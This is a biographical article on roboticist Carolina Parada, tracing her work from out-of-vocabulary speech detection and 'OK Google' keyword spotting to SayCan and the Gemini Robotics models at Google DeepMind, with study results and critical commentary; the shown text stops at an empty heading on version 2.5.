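# Carolina Parada: from speech recognition research to head of robotics at Google DeepMind

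## Training, speech recognition at Google and self-driving cars at Nvidia

Carolina Parada is an electrical engineer and machine-learning researcher who heads robotics at Google DeepMind as a senior director. She earned a bachelor's degree in 2004 and a master's in 2006 at Washington State University, and by December 2009 she was doing speech research at Johns Hopkins University. She joined Google's speech group in about 2010 or 2011 and stayed for seven years. She was still publishing from Google in 2017, but by November 2018 she had moved to the chip maker Nvidia, where she led work on camera perception for self-driving cars. She returned to Google around 2019 or 2020 to work on robots. Google Research's *Carolina Parada*, a profile page that predates her current post, gives the length of the two jobs (seven years and two) but no dates, so the years of her moves are estimates based on her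 papers and a November 2018 profile in Washington State Magazine.

### Education

Parada comes from Venezuela and was at engineering school in Caracas when Washington State University accepted her. At the university, according to Washington State Magazine, she worked for a couple of years for her engineering professor Shira Broschat on computer simulations for bioengineering and electromagnetics. For her master's degree she studied robotic control systems, the part of her training closest to her current work, though she spent more than a decade on speech and vision in between.

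Parada probably earned her doctorate at Johns Hopkins University. A speaker biography from the RAISE Summit, a technology conference, gives her the title "Dr.", and the slides of her December 2009 talk, *Contextual Information Improves OOV Detection in Speech* (Parada, 2009), carry the name of the university's Center for Language and Speech Processing. Johns Hopkins is inferred from that affiliation, since none of the conference biography, the Google profile and the magazine names the university, the year, the thesis title or the advisers.

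### Words missing from the list

Her research at Johns Hopkins dealt with a basic fault of speech recognisers, the programs that turn recorded speech into text. A recogniser of that period chose among the words on a fixed list. Given a stretch of sound A, it searched for the word sequence W with the highest probability, which Parada wrote as

Ŵ = arg max P(W | A) = arg max P(W) · P(A | W)

The first factor, P(W), comes from a language model, which learns from large amounts of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. The second, P(A | W), comes from an acoustic model, which learns from large numbers of transcribed recordings to estimate how likely the words W are to produce the sound A.

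The recogniser searches only sequences of words on its list, so it can never output an out-of-vocabulary word, one missing from the list, however clearly or often the speaker repeats it. Instead, it outputs the best fit it can build from the words it has. For example, "North dakota" became "north to coat a", and in a sentence about Slobodan Milosevic, the first name became "slow vote i mean".

Parada wrote the full paper behind the talk, *Contextual Information Improves OOV Detection in Speech* (2010), with Mark Dredze, Denis Filimonov and Frederick Jelinek. They pointed out that adding more words to the list has limited benefit, because new words keep appearing and a very long list can raise the error rate on ordinary words. The unknown words also tend to be names and foreign terms, which carry much of a sentence's information. The errors spread to the surrounding words and then to any translation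 or search program that uses the transcript. Parada and her colleagues wanted to find the affected parts of the transcript, so that a person could add the missing word to the list or a second program could spell it out by sound.

They started from a detector that Ariya Rastrow and others had published in 2009. It adds fragments to the word list, which are short sequences of speech sounds that can approximate an unfamiliar name. "Miklaszewski", for example, becomes five fragments. For each short region of the audio, the recogniser produces a set of competing words and fragments with a probability for each. A high total probability for the fragments suggests an unknown word. So does high entropy, −Σ p log p over the competing words, which is zero when a single word has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over many.

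Rastrow's detector classified each region separately. Parada and her co-authors noticed that this loses information, because the recogniser usually breaks an unknown word into several known ones. In their training data, 52% of the affected runs covered two or more regions. They replaced the classifier with a conditional random field, a statistical model that picks the most probable labels for the whole sequence at once, so that a likely unknown word in one region raises the probability for its neighbours. They also added the surrounding words as evidence. After "former president", for instance, the next word is probably "of" or a name, so if the recogniser offers neither, an error is likely. They then used a grammar-based language model to compare the probability of the recognised sentence with that of the same sentence with the doubtful word replaced by an "unknown word" marker.

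The data was 100 hours of English broadcast news, with five hours used to train the detector and 95 to test it. It contained 1,290 different words that were missing from the recogniser's 83,000-word vocabulary. At a threshold where the detector wrongly flagged 10% of the regions containing known words, the older method missed 42.6% of the regions containing unknown ones. Sequence labelling alone cut this by about five percentage points, using the neighbouring words cut it by another four, and adding the grammar model by four more. The finished system missed 28.4%. The comparison is strict because it counts only unknown words that were also absent from the detector's training data.

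A 10% false-alarm rate is still high when unknown words are rare, and here they were only about 2% of the words. In a sample of 1,000 regions, 30 of them belonging to unknown words, the older detector would find about 17 of the 30 and the new one about 21, and each would also wrongly flag 97 of the other regions. That is tolerable for drawing up a list for a human annotator, but it is a poor starting point for correcting transcripts automatically. Automatic correction would also require working out what the missing word was, which was the next task.

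Parada had already sketched a way to do that in her 2009 slides, using the context, the sound and the web. She followed it up in *A spoken term detection framework for recovering out-of-vocabulary words using the web* (2010), written with Abhinav Sethy, Dredze and Jelinek. Spoken term detection means searching recordings for a given word, a problem she had worked on with Sethy the year before. *Learning Sub-Word Units for Open Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2011), which she wrote with Dredze, Sethy and Rastrow, dealt with how to learn the fragments, or sub-word units, that a recogniser needs for words outside its list.

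Out-of-vocabulary words remained a problem after this work. In a 2019 Johns Hopkins thesis, *Strategies for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Words in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Zhang observed that most recognisers in industrial use still had a closed vocabulary.

### "OK Google"

At Google, the constraint on Parada's work became the size of the program rather than the length of the word list. Google Research credits her with driving several research and engineering efforts behind "OK Google", the Google Assistant and Voice Search. Her papers from these years have two to eleven authors and do not specify who did what, so they show what she worked on but little about who had which idea.

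"OK Google" depends on keyword spotting, in which a program on the phone listens continuously for one fixed phrase. The phone connects to Google's servers, where a full recogniser handles the command, only after the program detects the phrase. The program runs on the phone's battery and uses a small share of its memory. Processor use and power consumption grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), so running a large recogniser continuously and searching its transcript for the phrase would use too much power.

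Parada, Chen and Heigold presented a small neural network to detect a wake phrase in 2014. The following year, *Automatic Gain Control and Multi-Style Training for Robust Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, by Prabhavalkar, Alvarez and colleagues, described a version with about 240,000 parameters. Every hundredth of a second, this version estimates the probability that the current sound belongs to each word of the phrase, or to none of them. The program averages these estimates over the last 30 steps, finds the highest values that occur in the right order, and takes their geometric mean as the score. If the best values for a two-word phrase are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and the device wakes if 0.6 is above the threshold.

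Lowering the threshold causes more false accepts, in which the device wakes although nobody has said the phrase, while raising it causes more false rejects, in which the device fails to wake when somebody has. Reducing both errors takes a better detector or more information.

The 2014 detector worked well in quiet rooms but badly from a distance. Rohit Prabhavalkar, Raziel Alvarez, Parada, Preetum Nakkiran and Tara Sainath tried two remedies. The first was multi-style training, in which they mixed recorded car and cafeteria noise into the training examples. The second was automatic gain control, which amplifies faint sound before it reaches the network. Ordinary gain control is designed for a signal that is present most of the time, but a keyword detector picks up no speech for most of the day. Their version therefore keeps running estimates of the loudness of speech and of background sound,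 and amplifies mainly what looks like speech. They tested on fourteen phrases, such as "play music" and "answer call" but not "OK Google", with the threshold set at one false accept per hour of speech. The false-reject rates were as follows.

| Condition | Original detector | Noise in training | Gain control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, close | 6.34% | 6.48% | 5.56% | 4.93% |
| Car noise, close | 8.85% | 7.87% | 12.41% | 9.79% |
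| Cafeteria noise, close | 11.24% | 8.83% | 22.02% | 16.04% |
| Quiet, 100 cm | 46.36% | 46.61% | 10.72% | 10.98% |
| Car noise, 100 cm | 47.00% | 46.97% | 11.97% | 10.31% |

The relative improvement of up to 75% comes from the bottom two rows, where the researchers simulated a metre between speaker and microphone. Nearly all of that improvement came from gain control. Close to the microphone in a cafeteria, the combination performed worse than the original detector, though the difference was not statistically significant across the fourteen phrases. When the team shrank the network to about 40,000 parameters, the cafeteria loss became significant (16.61% to 25.25% false rejects). Even so, the small network with both remedies averaged 16.7% false rejects over the five conditions, against 24% for the original detector, which was six times the size. In a companion paper, Nakkiran, Alvarez,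 Parada and colleagues (2015) made a detector 75% smaller without loss of performance by forcing the weights of its first layer into a simpler pattern.

Two years later, the group tried another way to reduce false accepts, in which a device wakes although nobody has said the wake phrase. *Keyword Spotting for Google Assistant Using Contextual Speech Recognition*, a 2017 paper by Assaf Hurwitz Michaely, Xuedong Zhang, Gabor Simko, Parada and Petar Aleksic, describes a second check on the server, with the detector on the device left unchanged. The device sends the audio of the wake phrase along with the command. The server's large recogniser transcribes both together, and the server drops the request if "OK Google" or "Hey Google" is missing from the transcript. The recogniser's language model had been trained on queries without a wake phrase and would have treated one as improbable, so the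 team added an optional slot for the phrase at the start of the sentence and tuned how readily the recogniser would fill it.

They tested the check on clips that had already woken a device. Human raters found no wake phrase in 832 of these clips. The server let 88 of them (10.58%) through and stopped the other 744, which is the 89% reduction in false accepts reported in the paper. It also wrongly dropped about 124 of the 82,987 clips of genuine requests. Without the server check, every clip that wakes the device goes through, so the check raised the false-reject rate from zero to 0.15% (rounded to 0.2% in the paper's abstract). This rate doesn't include requests where the device itself missed the "OK Google".

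Suppose a group of devices wakes 1,000 times and 100 of these are mistakes. With the second check, about 11 mistakes remain, and one or two of the 900 genuine commands go unanswered. If an unwanted response and a lost command are equally annoying, the check is worth having as long as at least about one wake-up in 600 is false. The tradeoff is worse for timers and alarms, where between 2.7% and 3.5% of genuine requests were lost, probably because the device was ringing at the time. The check stops the device from responding to a false wake-up, but the audio has already gone to Google's server by then.

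Sending the whole utterance also improved the transcripts. Previously, the system had to cut the audio between the wake phrase and the command, so if a user ran the two together, it could transcribe "switch off alarm" as "which off alarm". On general American queries, the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, fell from 10.3% to 6.8%. Later Google research by Chang, Prakash and colleagues (2022), *Streaming Intended Query Detection using E2E Modeling for Continued Conversation*, proposed a model that detects speech meant for the device, so users don't have to repeat the wake phrase at every turn of a conversation.

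### The end of a sentence, and a recogniser on a phone

A voice assistant must also decide when the user has finished speaking. The usual method was to wait for a fixed interval of silence, which either cuts off people who pause to think or makes everyone wait. Shannon, Simko and colleagues (2017), including Shuo-Yiin Chang and Parada, argued in *Improved End-of-Query Detection for Streaming Speech Recognition* that detecting silence and detecting the end of a query are different tasks. They changed the training objective so that a network with memory of past sounds would learn to use cues that can indicate whether a pause is final, such as a drawn-out "um" or the speaker's earlier pace. In the same year, Chang, Li and colleagues (2017), including Sainath, Simko and Parada, changed the network's design instead, in *Endpoint Detection Using Grid Long Short-Term Memory Networks for Streaming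 Speech Recognition*. Their system responded about 100 milliseconds sooner than the group's previous best, a 16% reduction.

The group faced the problem of unknown names again when it put a complete recogniser on a phone. *Personalized Speech Recognition on Mobile Devices* (McGraw, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2016) describes the system, which ran without a network connection on a Nexus 5, Google's 2013 smartphone. Parada was one of the eleven authors, with Ouais Alsharif, Alvarez, Françoise Beaufays, Montse Gonzalez Arenas, Alexander Gruenstein, Kanishka Rao, Haşim Sak and David Rybach. The whole system took up 20.3 megabytes and ran seven times faster than real time. Its word error rate on open-ended dictation was 13.5%, against 11.3% with a much larger acoustic model of the kind that ran on servers. Much of the reduction in size came from storing the acoustic model's parameters as 8-bit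 integers, which shrank the model from 11.9 to 3 megabytes and reduced accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

The phone's vocabulary was limited to 64,000 words, and most people had friends whose names were not all included. On recordings of contact names alone, the error rate was 70.3%. The team therefore trained the language model with a placeholder wherever a contact name could occur. The phone filled the placeholder from the user's address book during recognition, using a small network to guess the pronunciations. With 50 candidate names and the recogniser biased towards them, the error rate fell to 17.7%; with two candidates, as when the phone asks which of two Johns the user means, it fell to 12.8%. Choosing a name from an address book is a much easier problem than the one Parada had worked on at Johns Hopkins, where nobody could say in advance what the missing word might be.

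### Camera perception at Nvidia

At Nvidia, Parada moved from working with sound to working with images. In November 2018 she was a senior manager there, with a team working on machine perception for self-driving cars. She told Washington State Magazine that the variety of things a car encounters made the work difficult. A computer needs many examples to tell a leafless tree from a thin teenager standing at the kerb, and it also has to do this in rain, in fog and at night. Road signs and markings differ between countries. The article gives no test results, so it doesn't show how far the team got.

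Her best-known example came from the earlier job. "The system learns what you give it," she said, explaining that a voice system trained on more male voices than female ones ends up tuned to male voices. The technology industry had a lot of male voices, and developers tested early versions on themselves, which was one of her reasons for wanting diverse teams. The mechanism is real, as the noise experiments of 2015 illustrate. Adding cafeteria noise to the training examples cut false rejects in a cafeteria from 11.24% to 8.83% but did not help with speakers a metre away. The size of the effect of male and female voices in Google's own products is unclear from these sources. She gave the magazine no figures, and the keyword-spotting studies by Prabhavalkar and colleagues and Michaely and colleagues break down error rates by noise, distance, phrase or type of command, but not by the speaker's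 sex.

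## Robotics research at Google and the merger with DeepMind

The earliest dated evidence of Parada's robotics work at Google is a paper from April 2022, two or three years after her estimated return to the company. According to her Google Research profile, she was a senior engineering manager who led the robot mobility and robot vision groups. These groups used machine learning to make mobile robots safe, autonomous and agile in places where people live and work.

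One paper on the profile is about how a robot can find things that people often move, such as fruit, glasses and phones. The robot learns how likely it is to spot each object from each place it can drive to. It treats places it knows little about as promising until it has looked there, and plans its route to find the object as soon as possible.

### Performer-MPC: learning what good movement costs

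A robot may reach its goal but still be unpleasant to share a corridor with. In *Learning Model Predictive Controllers with Real-Time Attention for Real-World Navigation*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by changing model predictive control, a standard navigation method. The controller repeatedly predicts where a sequence of speeds and turns would take the robot over a short period, adds up the penalties for the predicted path, and searches for the sequence with the lowest total. Engineers normally write the penalties by hand. Here the hand-written part penalised speed, sharp turning, closeness to obstacles and distance from the goal.

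That is a poor guide at a blind corner, where the shortest path hugs the inside wall and the robot may meet somebody coming the other way. The team kept the hand-written cost, c̄, and added a learned one:

c(z) = c̄(z) + zᵀPᵀPz + qᵀz

The vector z holds the robot's position, heading, speed and turn rate. A neural network computes the numbers in P and q from a map of the free and occupied space around the robot, so the optimal path depends on the scene.

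In an invented example, suppose the robot swings y metres wide of the shortest path around a corner, and the hand-written cost is y². This cost is lowest at y = 0, so the robot cuts the corner. If the network outputs P = 1 and q = −4, it adds y² − 4y to the cost. The total, 2y² − 4y, is lowest at y = 1, so the robot swings one metre wide even though nobody wrote a rule about corners.

The network learns P and q from demonstrations. For each stretch of a demonstration, the planner finds the path that minimizes the current cost function. The training program measures how far this path is from the demonstrated one and adjusts the network to narrow the gap. To make this adjustment, it uses the implicit function theorem to calculate how the planner's path changes when the cost function changes slightly.

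All of this had to run on the robot's own processor, so the team used a Performer, a variant of the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models). A Performer's computing time grows in proportion to the number of patches in the map rather than the square of that number. One round of planning took 8.3 milliseconds, so a decision, which needed about ten rounds, took less than the target of a tenth of a second.

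The researchers compared Performer-MPC with the standard controller, which had no learned cost, and with a "direct" controller, which used the same network to predict where the robot should go next. In a simulated doorway test with 100 pairs of start and goal positions, the standard controller got through 24 times and Performer-MPC 86 times. The standard controller tended to drive to the point on the wall nearest the goal and stay there. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that an ordinary route planner would also have helped with that, so the test mainly demonstrates that the cost can be learned.

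They reported that Performer-MPC was more than 40% better than the standard controller at reaching the goal on a real obstacle course of 4.5 by 10 metres. It was trained on about 40 minutes of a person driving the robot, including ten minutes of freeing it when it got stuck. Each controller had only ten runs, so the difference amounts to a few runs.

The other headline figure, an improvement of more than 65% on social measures, comes from two tests with people. In one, the robot and a pedestrian approached a blind corner from opposite sides, and in the other, a person stood in the robot's way. The pedestrian and an observer each answered a questionnaire on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The average scores were as follows.

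| Situation | Standard controller | Direct controller | Performer-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind corner used in training | 1.88 | 4.16 | 3.88 |
| New blind corner | 2.38 | 3.17 (20% of runs failed) | 3.87 |
| Person in the way, place used in training | 1.55 | 4.20 (5% failed) | 4.39 |
| Person in the way, new place | 1.96 | 4.08 (5% failed) | 4.10 |

Performer-MPC scored about 1.5 to 2.8 points higher than the standard controller on the five-point scale. I'd put less weight on the exact scores because all nine participants were members of the research team. They did not know which controller was running, but they were used to these robots. The researchers described the exercise as a pilot study that could not establish statistical significance.

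The comparison with the direct controller is more informative about the method. The direct controller did slightly better at the corner where the team had collected demonstrations but clearly worse at a new one, which suggests that keeping the planner helped the learned behaviour carry over. But the team trained a separate cost function for each situation and did not know whether one could handle several. In the tests with a person in the way, both learned controllers tended to memorise the walls and furniture and sometimes failed to respond to the person, until the team randomly added and removed obstacles in the training maps. Choromanski and Xiao (2023) wrote in *Performer-MPC*, their summary for Google, that such controllers can learn socially acceptable behaviour that generalises well. The evidence supports this for a new corner or a new room, but not for a new kind of encounter.

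Parada is the second-to-last of the paper's seventeen authors. That position often goes to a senior adviser or manager, but the paper does not state what she did.

### SayCan: choosing what to do next

The other large project of 2022 was SayCan, a system for carrying out spoken-style requests in an office kitchen. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), which lists every author's contribution, credits Parada with advising on the project, managing the team, and helping to set the research direction and write the paper. It credits Karol Hausman, Brian Ichter, Sergey Levine, Alexander Toshev and Fei Xia with designing or implementing SayCan itself.

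A language model contains a lot of information about household tasks but none about the robot's situation. When asked to help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if there isn't one in the room. SayCan therefore gave the language model a fixed list of skills to choose from, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". The robot used a single learned policy, which maps sensor readings to actions, to pick up any of the objects, and conventional motion planning to drive and put things down.

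For each skill on the list, the language model estimates how likely the skill's description is to be the next step towards the request. A value function estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at the skill from where it is now. The program multiplies the two estimates, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.

Suppose somebody says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. The first choice might look like this, with invented numbers.

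| Skill | Useful for the request | Likely to succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Find an apple | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

If the robot used only the language score, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying the two scores makes it find one first. The program then adds "find a sponge" to the text of the plan and scores the whole list again. With the sponge now in front of the robot, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, the highest on the list. The cycle continues until the highest-scoring option is "done".

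The calculation resembles the product of two probabilities in Parada's speech work and has the same limit. SayCan could not do anything that required a skill missing from its list.

A value function can stand in for a probability of success because the robot received a reward of 1 in training for completing a skill and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the chance of success. In the working system, though, only picking things up used a learned value function, and the team had to rescale its output. The score for driving somewhere depended on distance, the team assumed that putting an object down was always possible, and "done" had a fixed score of 0.1. The team also gave the robot the locations of objects in advance.

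Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, on 101 instructions involving 15 objects and five locations. A result counted as a success if at least two of three judges agreed that it was. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, it chose a correct plan for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74%, compared with 81% and 60% in a real kitchen. The move affected the robot's physical skills more than its planning. It failed to complete about a quarter of its correct plans in the real kitchen, up from about an eighth in the mock one.

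In the mock kitchen, the robot completed all 15 single-step instructions but only 47% of the long ones, such as throwing away a spilled coke and then bringing something to clean up with. It did equally badly when the request described an object loosely, such as "something to quench my thirst". Of the planning errors, 65% came from the language model and 35% from the estimates of what the robot could do. On long requests, the language model often stopped early, after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation ("a snack that isn't an apple"), but did better when the team had it write a short explanation before choosing.

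To find out how much the value functions contributed, the team ran the planner without them, and the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The value functions therefore cut planning errors by about half, a large effect but less than the near doubling of performance claimed in the paper's introduction. They helped most with instructions that depended on where the robot was or what it was already holding, raising the success rate from 18% to 64%. A better language model also helped, with the robot completing 74% of the instructions using PaLM and 61% using FLAN, an older and smaller model.

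New skills were easy to add to SayCan's planning but hard for the robot to perform. When the team added opening and closing drawers, the system planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them because it didn't open the drawer far enough or close it fully. SayCan also had no good way to react when a skill failed despite a high score.

Google then dropped the list of skills. In July 2023, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) presented *RT-2*, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, all in a single model. In *Speaking robot*, Vanhoucke (2023) compared the earlier use of separate reasoning and movement systems to an imperfect game of telephone. In more than 6,000 trials, RT-2 did no better than its predecessor, RT-1, on tasks from its training data, but it succeeded at 62% of unfamiliar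 tasks, compared with 32% for RT-1. The later Gemini Robotics models separate planning from movement again, pairing a planning model with a VLA.

### The merger and the new head of robotics

By the time RT-2 came out, the robotics researchers were part of Google DeepMind, which Google had formed in April 2023 by combining the Brain team from Google Research with DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory. Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that Hassabis would run the new unit and Jeff Dean would become Google's chief scientist. Their list of the two groups' achievements included game playing, protein structures and software, but no robotics. In August 2026 Hassabis was stepping aside to take a role focused more on the scientific side of AI, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

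Google and DeepMind both had robotics teams. Vincent Vanhoucke had founded Parada's team at Google. Like her, he had come from speech recognition, and his Google Research profile page, *Vincent Vanhoucke*, credits him with helping to build the deep-learning system behind Google Voice Search. Kanishka Rao, who co-led SayCan, had also worked with Parada on the 2016 phone speech recogniser. DeepMind's robotics chief said in 2021 that the field was ten years behind the rest of AI, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind hires Boston Dynamics CTO, deepens push into robotics* (2025).

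Vanhoucke was the first to lead the combined team. He signed the July 2023 announcement of RT-2 as Google DeepMind's head of robotics, and USC Viterbi's *Trojan Trio Make Waves at Google DeepMind* (2023) still gave him that title in October. Francesco Nori, who had joined DeepMind in 2017 after working on control of the humanoid robot iCub, became a director of robotics after the merger, according to a speaker biography from the trade-fair organiser Messe München.

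Parada's papers from these years cover several kinds of robot. Her author page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, lists RT-1 from December 2022 and three papers from the following two years, though the list may be incomplete:

- *Barkour* (May 2023), a benchmark for the agility of four-legged robots
- *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (January 2024)
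- *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (February 2024)

Parada did not co-write the paper on RT-2, the model that began Google's work on VLAs, although she had co-written the one on its predecessor. She now announces the company's VLAs.

Vanhoucke left for the self-driving car company Waymo in June 2024, according to *Vincent Vanhoucke*, a page on The Org, which collects company organisation charts. Parada probably took over from him between then and early 2025. Her name is on Google DeepMind's announcement of 12 March 2025, *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*. The earliest dated page that calls her head of robotics is *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025), from 1 April 2025. Her rank is less clear. CES, the technology trade show, listed her as a senior director in January 2026. That July, RAISE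 Summit called her a vice-president in the title of her keynote but "Senior Director" in her speaker biography.

Some of the researchers behind the earlier work now run or help run robotics companies. Levine, who helped design SayCan and was an author of RT-2, co-founded Physical Intelligence. Pete Florence, another RT-2 author, co-founded Generalist and is its chief executive. Both are listed with Parada as past speakers at the Humanoids Summit, a robotics conference.

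## Heading robotics at Google DeepMind: the Gemini Robotics models

Between March 2025 and November 2026, Parada announced five releases of Gemini Robotics, a family of robot-control models that her team builds on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. The team supplies the software, and most of the robots come from other companies, such as the Texas humanoid maker Apptronik.

The family has two main parts. A vision-language-action model (VLA), the same kind of model as RT-2, moves the robot. An embodied reasoning model (ER) interprets the scene, plans the steps of a task and calls the VLA to carry them out. SayCan divided the work in a similar way in 2022, but its language model could only pick from a fixed list of skills. The ER model isn't limited to such a list because it writes its instructions in ordinary words, although the VLA may still fail to follow those instructions.

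### How the two models share a task

In July 2026, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, described a demonstration with Apollo 2, Apptronik's humanoid. The instruction was to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin. Parada used the demonstration to show the VLA controlling a whole body, and a request this short may not need a planner. With both models running, it would go roughly like this:

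1. The ER model receives the request and the camera images. It finds the can, the shelves and the green bin, and breaks the task into steps.
2. It sends the VLA the first step as a plain instruction, such as "pick up the watering can".
3. The VLA turns the instruction and the images into movements of the legs, torso, arms and fingers.
4. The ER model checks the camera images to judge whether the robot is holding the can. If it is, the ER model sends the next step. If the can has slipped, it has the VLA try again or changes the plan.
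5. Once the can is in the green bin, the ER model ends the task.

The VLA's output still has to move the robot without toppling it. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting a smaller version of the VLA to humanoids, describes one way to do this. The VLA receives two images from cameras in the head, along with the positions of the upper-body joints, the tilt of the torso and the robot's height. It outputs the next 1.6 seconds of movement as target angles for the arms and hands and a speed and heading for the lower body. A separate controller, trained by trial and error, converts these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced. The VLA plans again only when the 1.6 seconds are over, so if somebody moves the can just after a plan begins, the robot may reach for the old spot for more than a second.

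### The first release

The team made the March 2025 VLA by training Gemini 2.0 further on robot data, mostly from ALOHA 2, a research robot with two arms and pincer-like grippers. Parada told Meares that the industry usually trained a model on a single task over and over until it could do it. Her team instead trained the model on a huge number of tasks, expecting it to eventually cope with new ones, and she said that it did.

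Parada's favourite evidence was the "slam dunk" test. Shortly before the announcement, the team gave an ALOHA robot unfamiliar objects and tasks. They put her shoe on the table and asked the robot to put pens in it, which it did after a moment. Then they found a toy basketball hoop and decided on the spot to ask for a slam dunk, which the robot managed on the first try. Parada said that the robot had never seen anything related to basketball. This can only be true of its robot training, because Gemini's training on text and images almost certainly included plenty of basketball. The slam dunk was only one success, but it illustrates why the team started from Gemini, since the VLA could connect a phrase Gemini had learned to a movement nobody had demonstrated.

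The team also ran a more systematic test of how the VLA coped with change. According to dansuh17 (2025), in *gemini robotics*, a personal blog's summary of the technical report, the changes were of three kinds:

- visual changes, such as an unfamiliar background or different lighting
- changes to the instruction, such as a paraphrase or a typing error
- changes that required different movements, such as a new position or shape for an object

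The team compared its model with a multi-task diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually refining random noise, and with π0, the VLA from Sergey Levine's company, Physical Intelligence. Parada reported that Gemini Robotics on average more than doubled the performance of other leading VLAs. But Google's researchers had reimplemented π0 themselves, so the size of the lead depends partly on how good their copy was.

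A different set of tests measured whether the ER model understood images, rather than whether a robot could carry out tasks. The Gemini Robotics Team wrote 400 multiple-choice questions about space, movement and the state of objects, and published them with its technical report, *Gemini Robotics* (2025). The best general Gemini 2.0 model answered 48.3% correctly, compared with 47.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised the scores to 54.8% and 50.5%.

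Training for robotics made a bigger difference to pointing. Asked to point at a particular part of an object, the ER model was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% for the Gemini 2.0 model it came from. It scored 45.0% at pointing to free space where something could go, compared with 63.8% for Molmo, a model that specialises in pointing. Though these scores are now dated, they show that the first ER model was far from reliable at locating things.

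In this release, the two models were still largely separate tools. The VLA moved the robot directly, while the ER model could write code for a robot's existing controllers. The ER model did not direct the VLA until the September release.

### On-Device and version 1.5

In June 2025, Parada's *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* introduced a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. It therefore works without a network connection, like the 2016 speech recogniser on a phone, and avoids the delay of sending images to a server. It was the first of the team's VLAs that outside developers could train further. Parada said that 50 to 100 demonstrations were enough to teach it a new task. The team tried this on seven tasks, including zipping up a lunch box and pouring salad dressing, and reported that the model did better than the best existing on-device VLA.

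Version 1.5 followed in September. As Parada (2025) explained in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, the VLA now writes out some reasoning in words before it moves. Asked to sort laundry by colour, it first works out that white clothes go in the white bin and everything else in the black one. It then picks a step, such as putting the red sweater in the black bin, and works out the movement, such as bringing the sweater closer so it is easier to pick up. Breaking a long task into short segments makes each one easier to carry out, and people can read the text to see what the robot is about to do.

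The ER model became able to use other software. For example, when asked to sort rubbish by local rules, it can look up the rules with Google Search, match them to the objects on the table and send the VLA one instruction at a time.

The other change was in transferring skills between embodiments, or robot bodies with different shapes, sensors and joints. A movement that works on one body usually doesn't work on another, so a team would have to collect new demonstrations for each robot. Parada reported that some tasks trained only on ALOHA 2 also worked on the Apollo humanoid and a pair of Franka arms, and vice versa, without specialising the model for each robot. This is the most direct support for her view that one model can serve many robots, although her announcement gives examples rather than success rates.

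### Version 2: legs, fingers and robot teams

Earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. Version 2, in July 2026, added walking, crouching and reaching, as in the watering-can demonstration. It also added control of a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and let different robots work together on a task. Google demonstrated this collaboration with Apollo 2 and two Franka arms.

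Parada wrote that the robots "have more to advance in movement speed" and that the team was still working towards human-level finger dexterity. Google DeepMind's success rates, relayed in Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2*, show that the robots' skills were uneven.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, whole body | Pick things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, whole body | Pick things up from a table | 68.4% |
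| Apollo 2, whole body | Pick things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka arms, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
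| Franka arms, two-fingered grippers | Sort various tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Franka arms, two-fingered grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

Excluding unscrewing a bulb, the five-fingered tasks average 38%. In a chart caption quoted in eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind said that this kind of manipulation "remains challenging". eesel AI concludes that the extra degrees of freedom made the results worse. That may be right, but the hands and the grippers performed different tasks, so the figures can't separate the effect of the hand from that of the task.

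The new ER model also had to be better at telling when a step was finished, because it now managed tasks that lasted several minutes and involved hundreds of decisions. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy for finding when an event occurs in a video, with an average error of just under a second. Labellerr reports only 57.4% for classifying how far a task has progressed. If the ER model misjudges whether a step is finished, it may move on too early or repeat the step, even when the VLA has made no mistake.

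A second version of the On-Device model came out at the same time. According to Parada, it can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's model card (2026) gives success rates after this adaptation for two robots that were not in the model's original training. The rate was 53.3% on the SO101, up from 6.7% for the previous version, and 75.6% on a robot made by Dexmate, up from 33.3%.

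### Version 2.5 and the Mercedes-Benz trial

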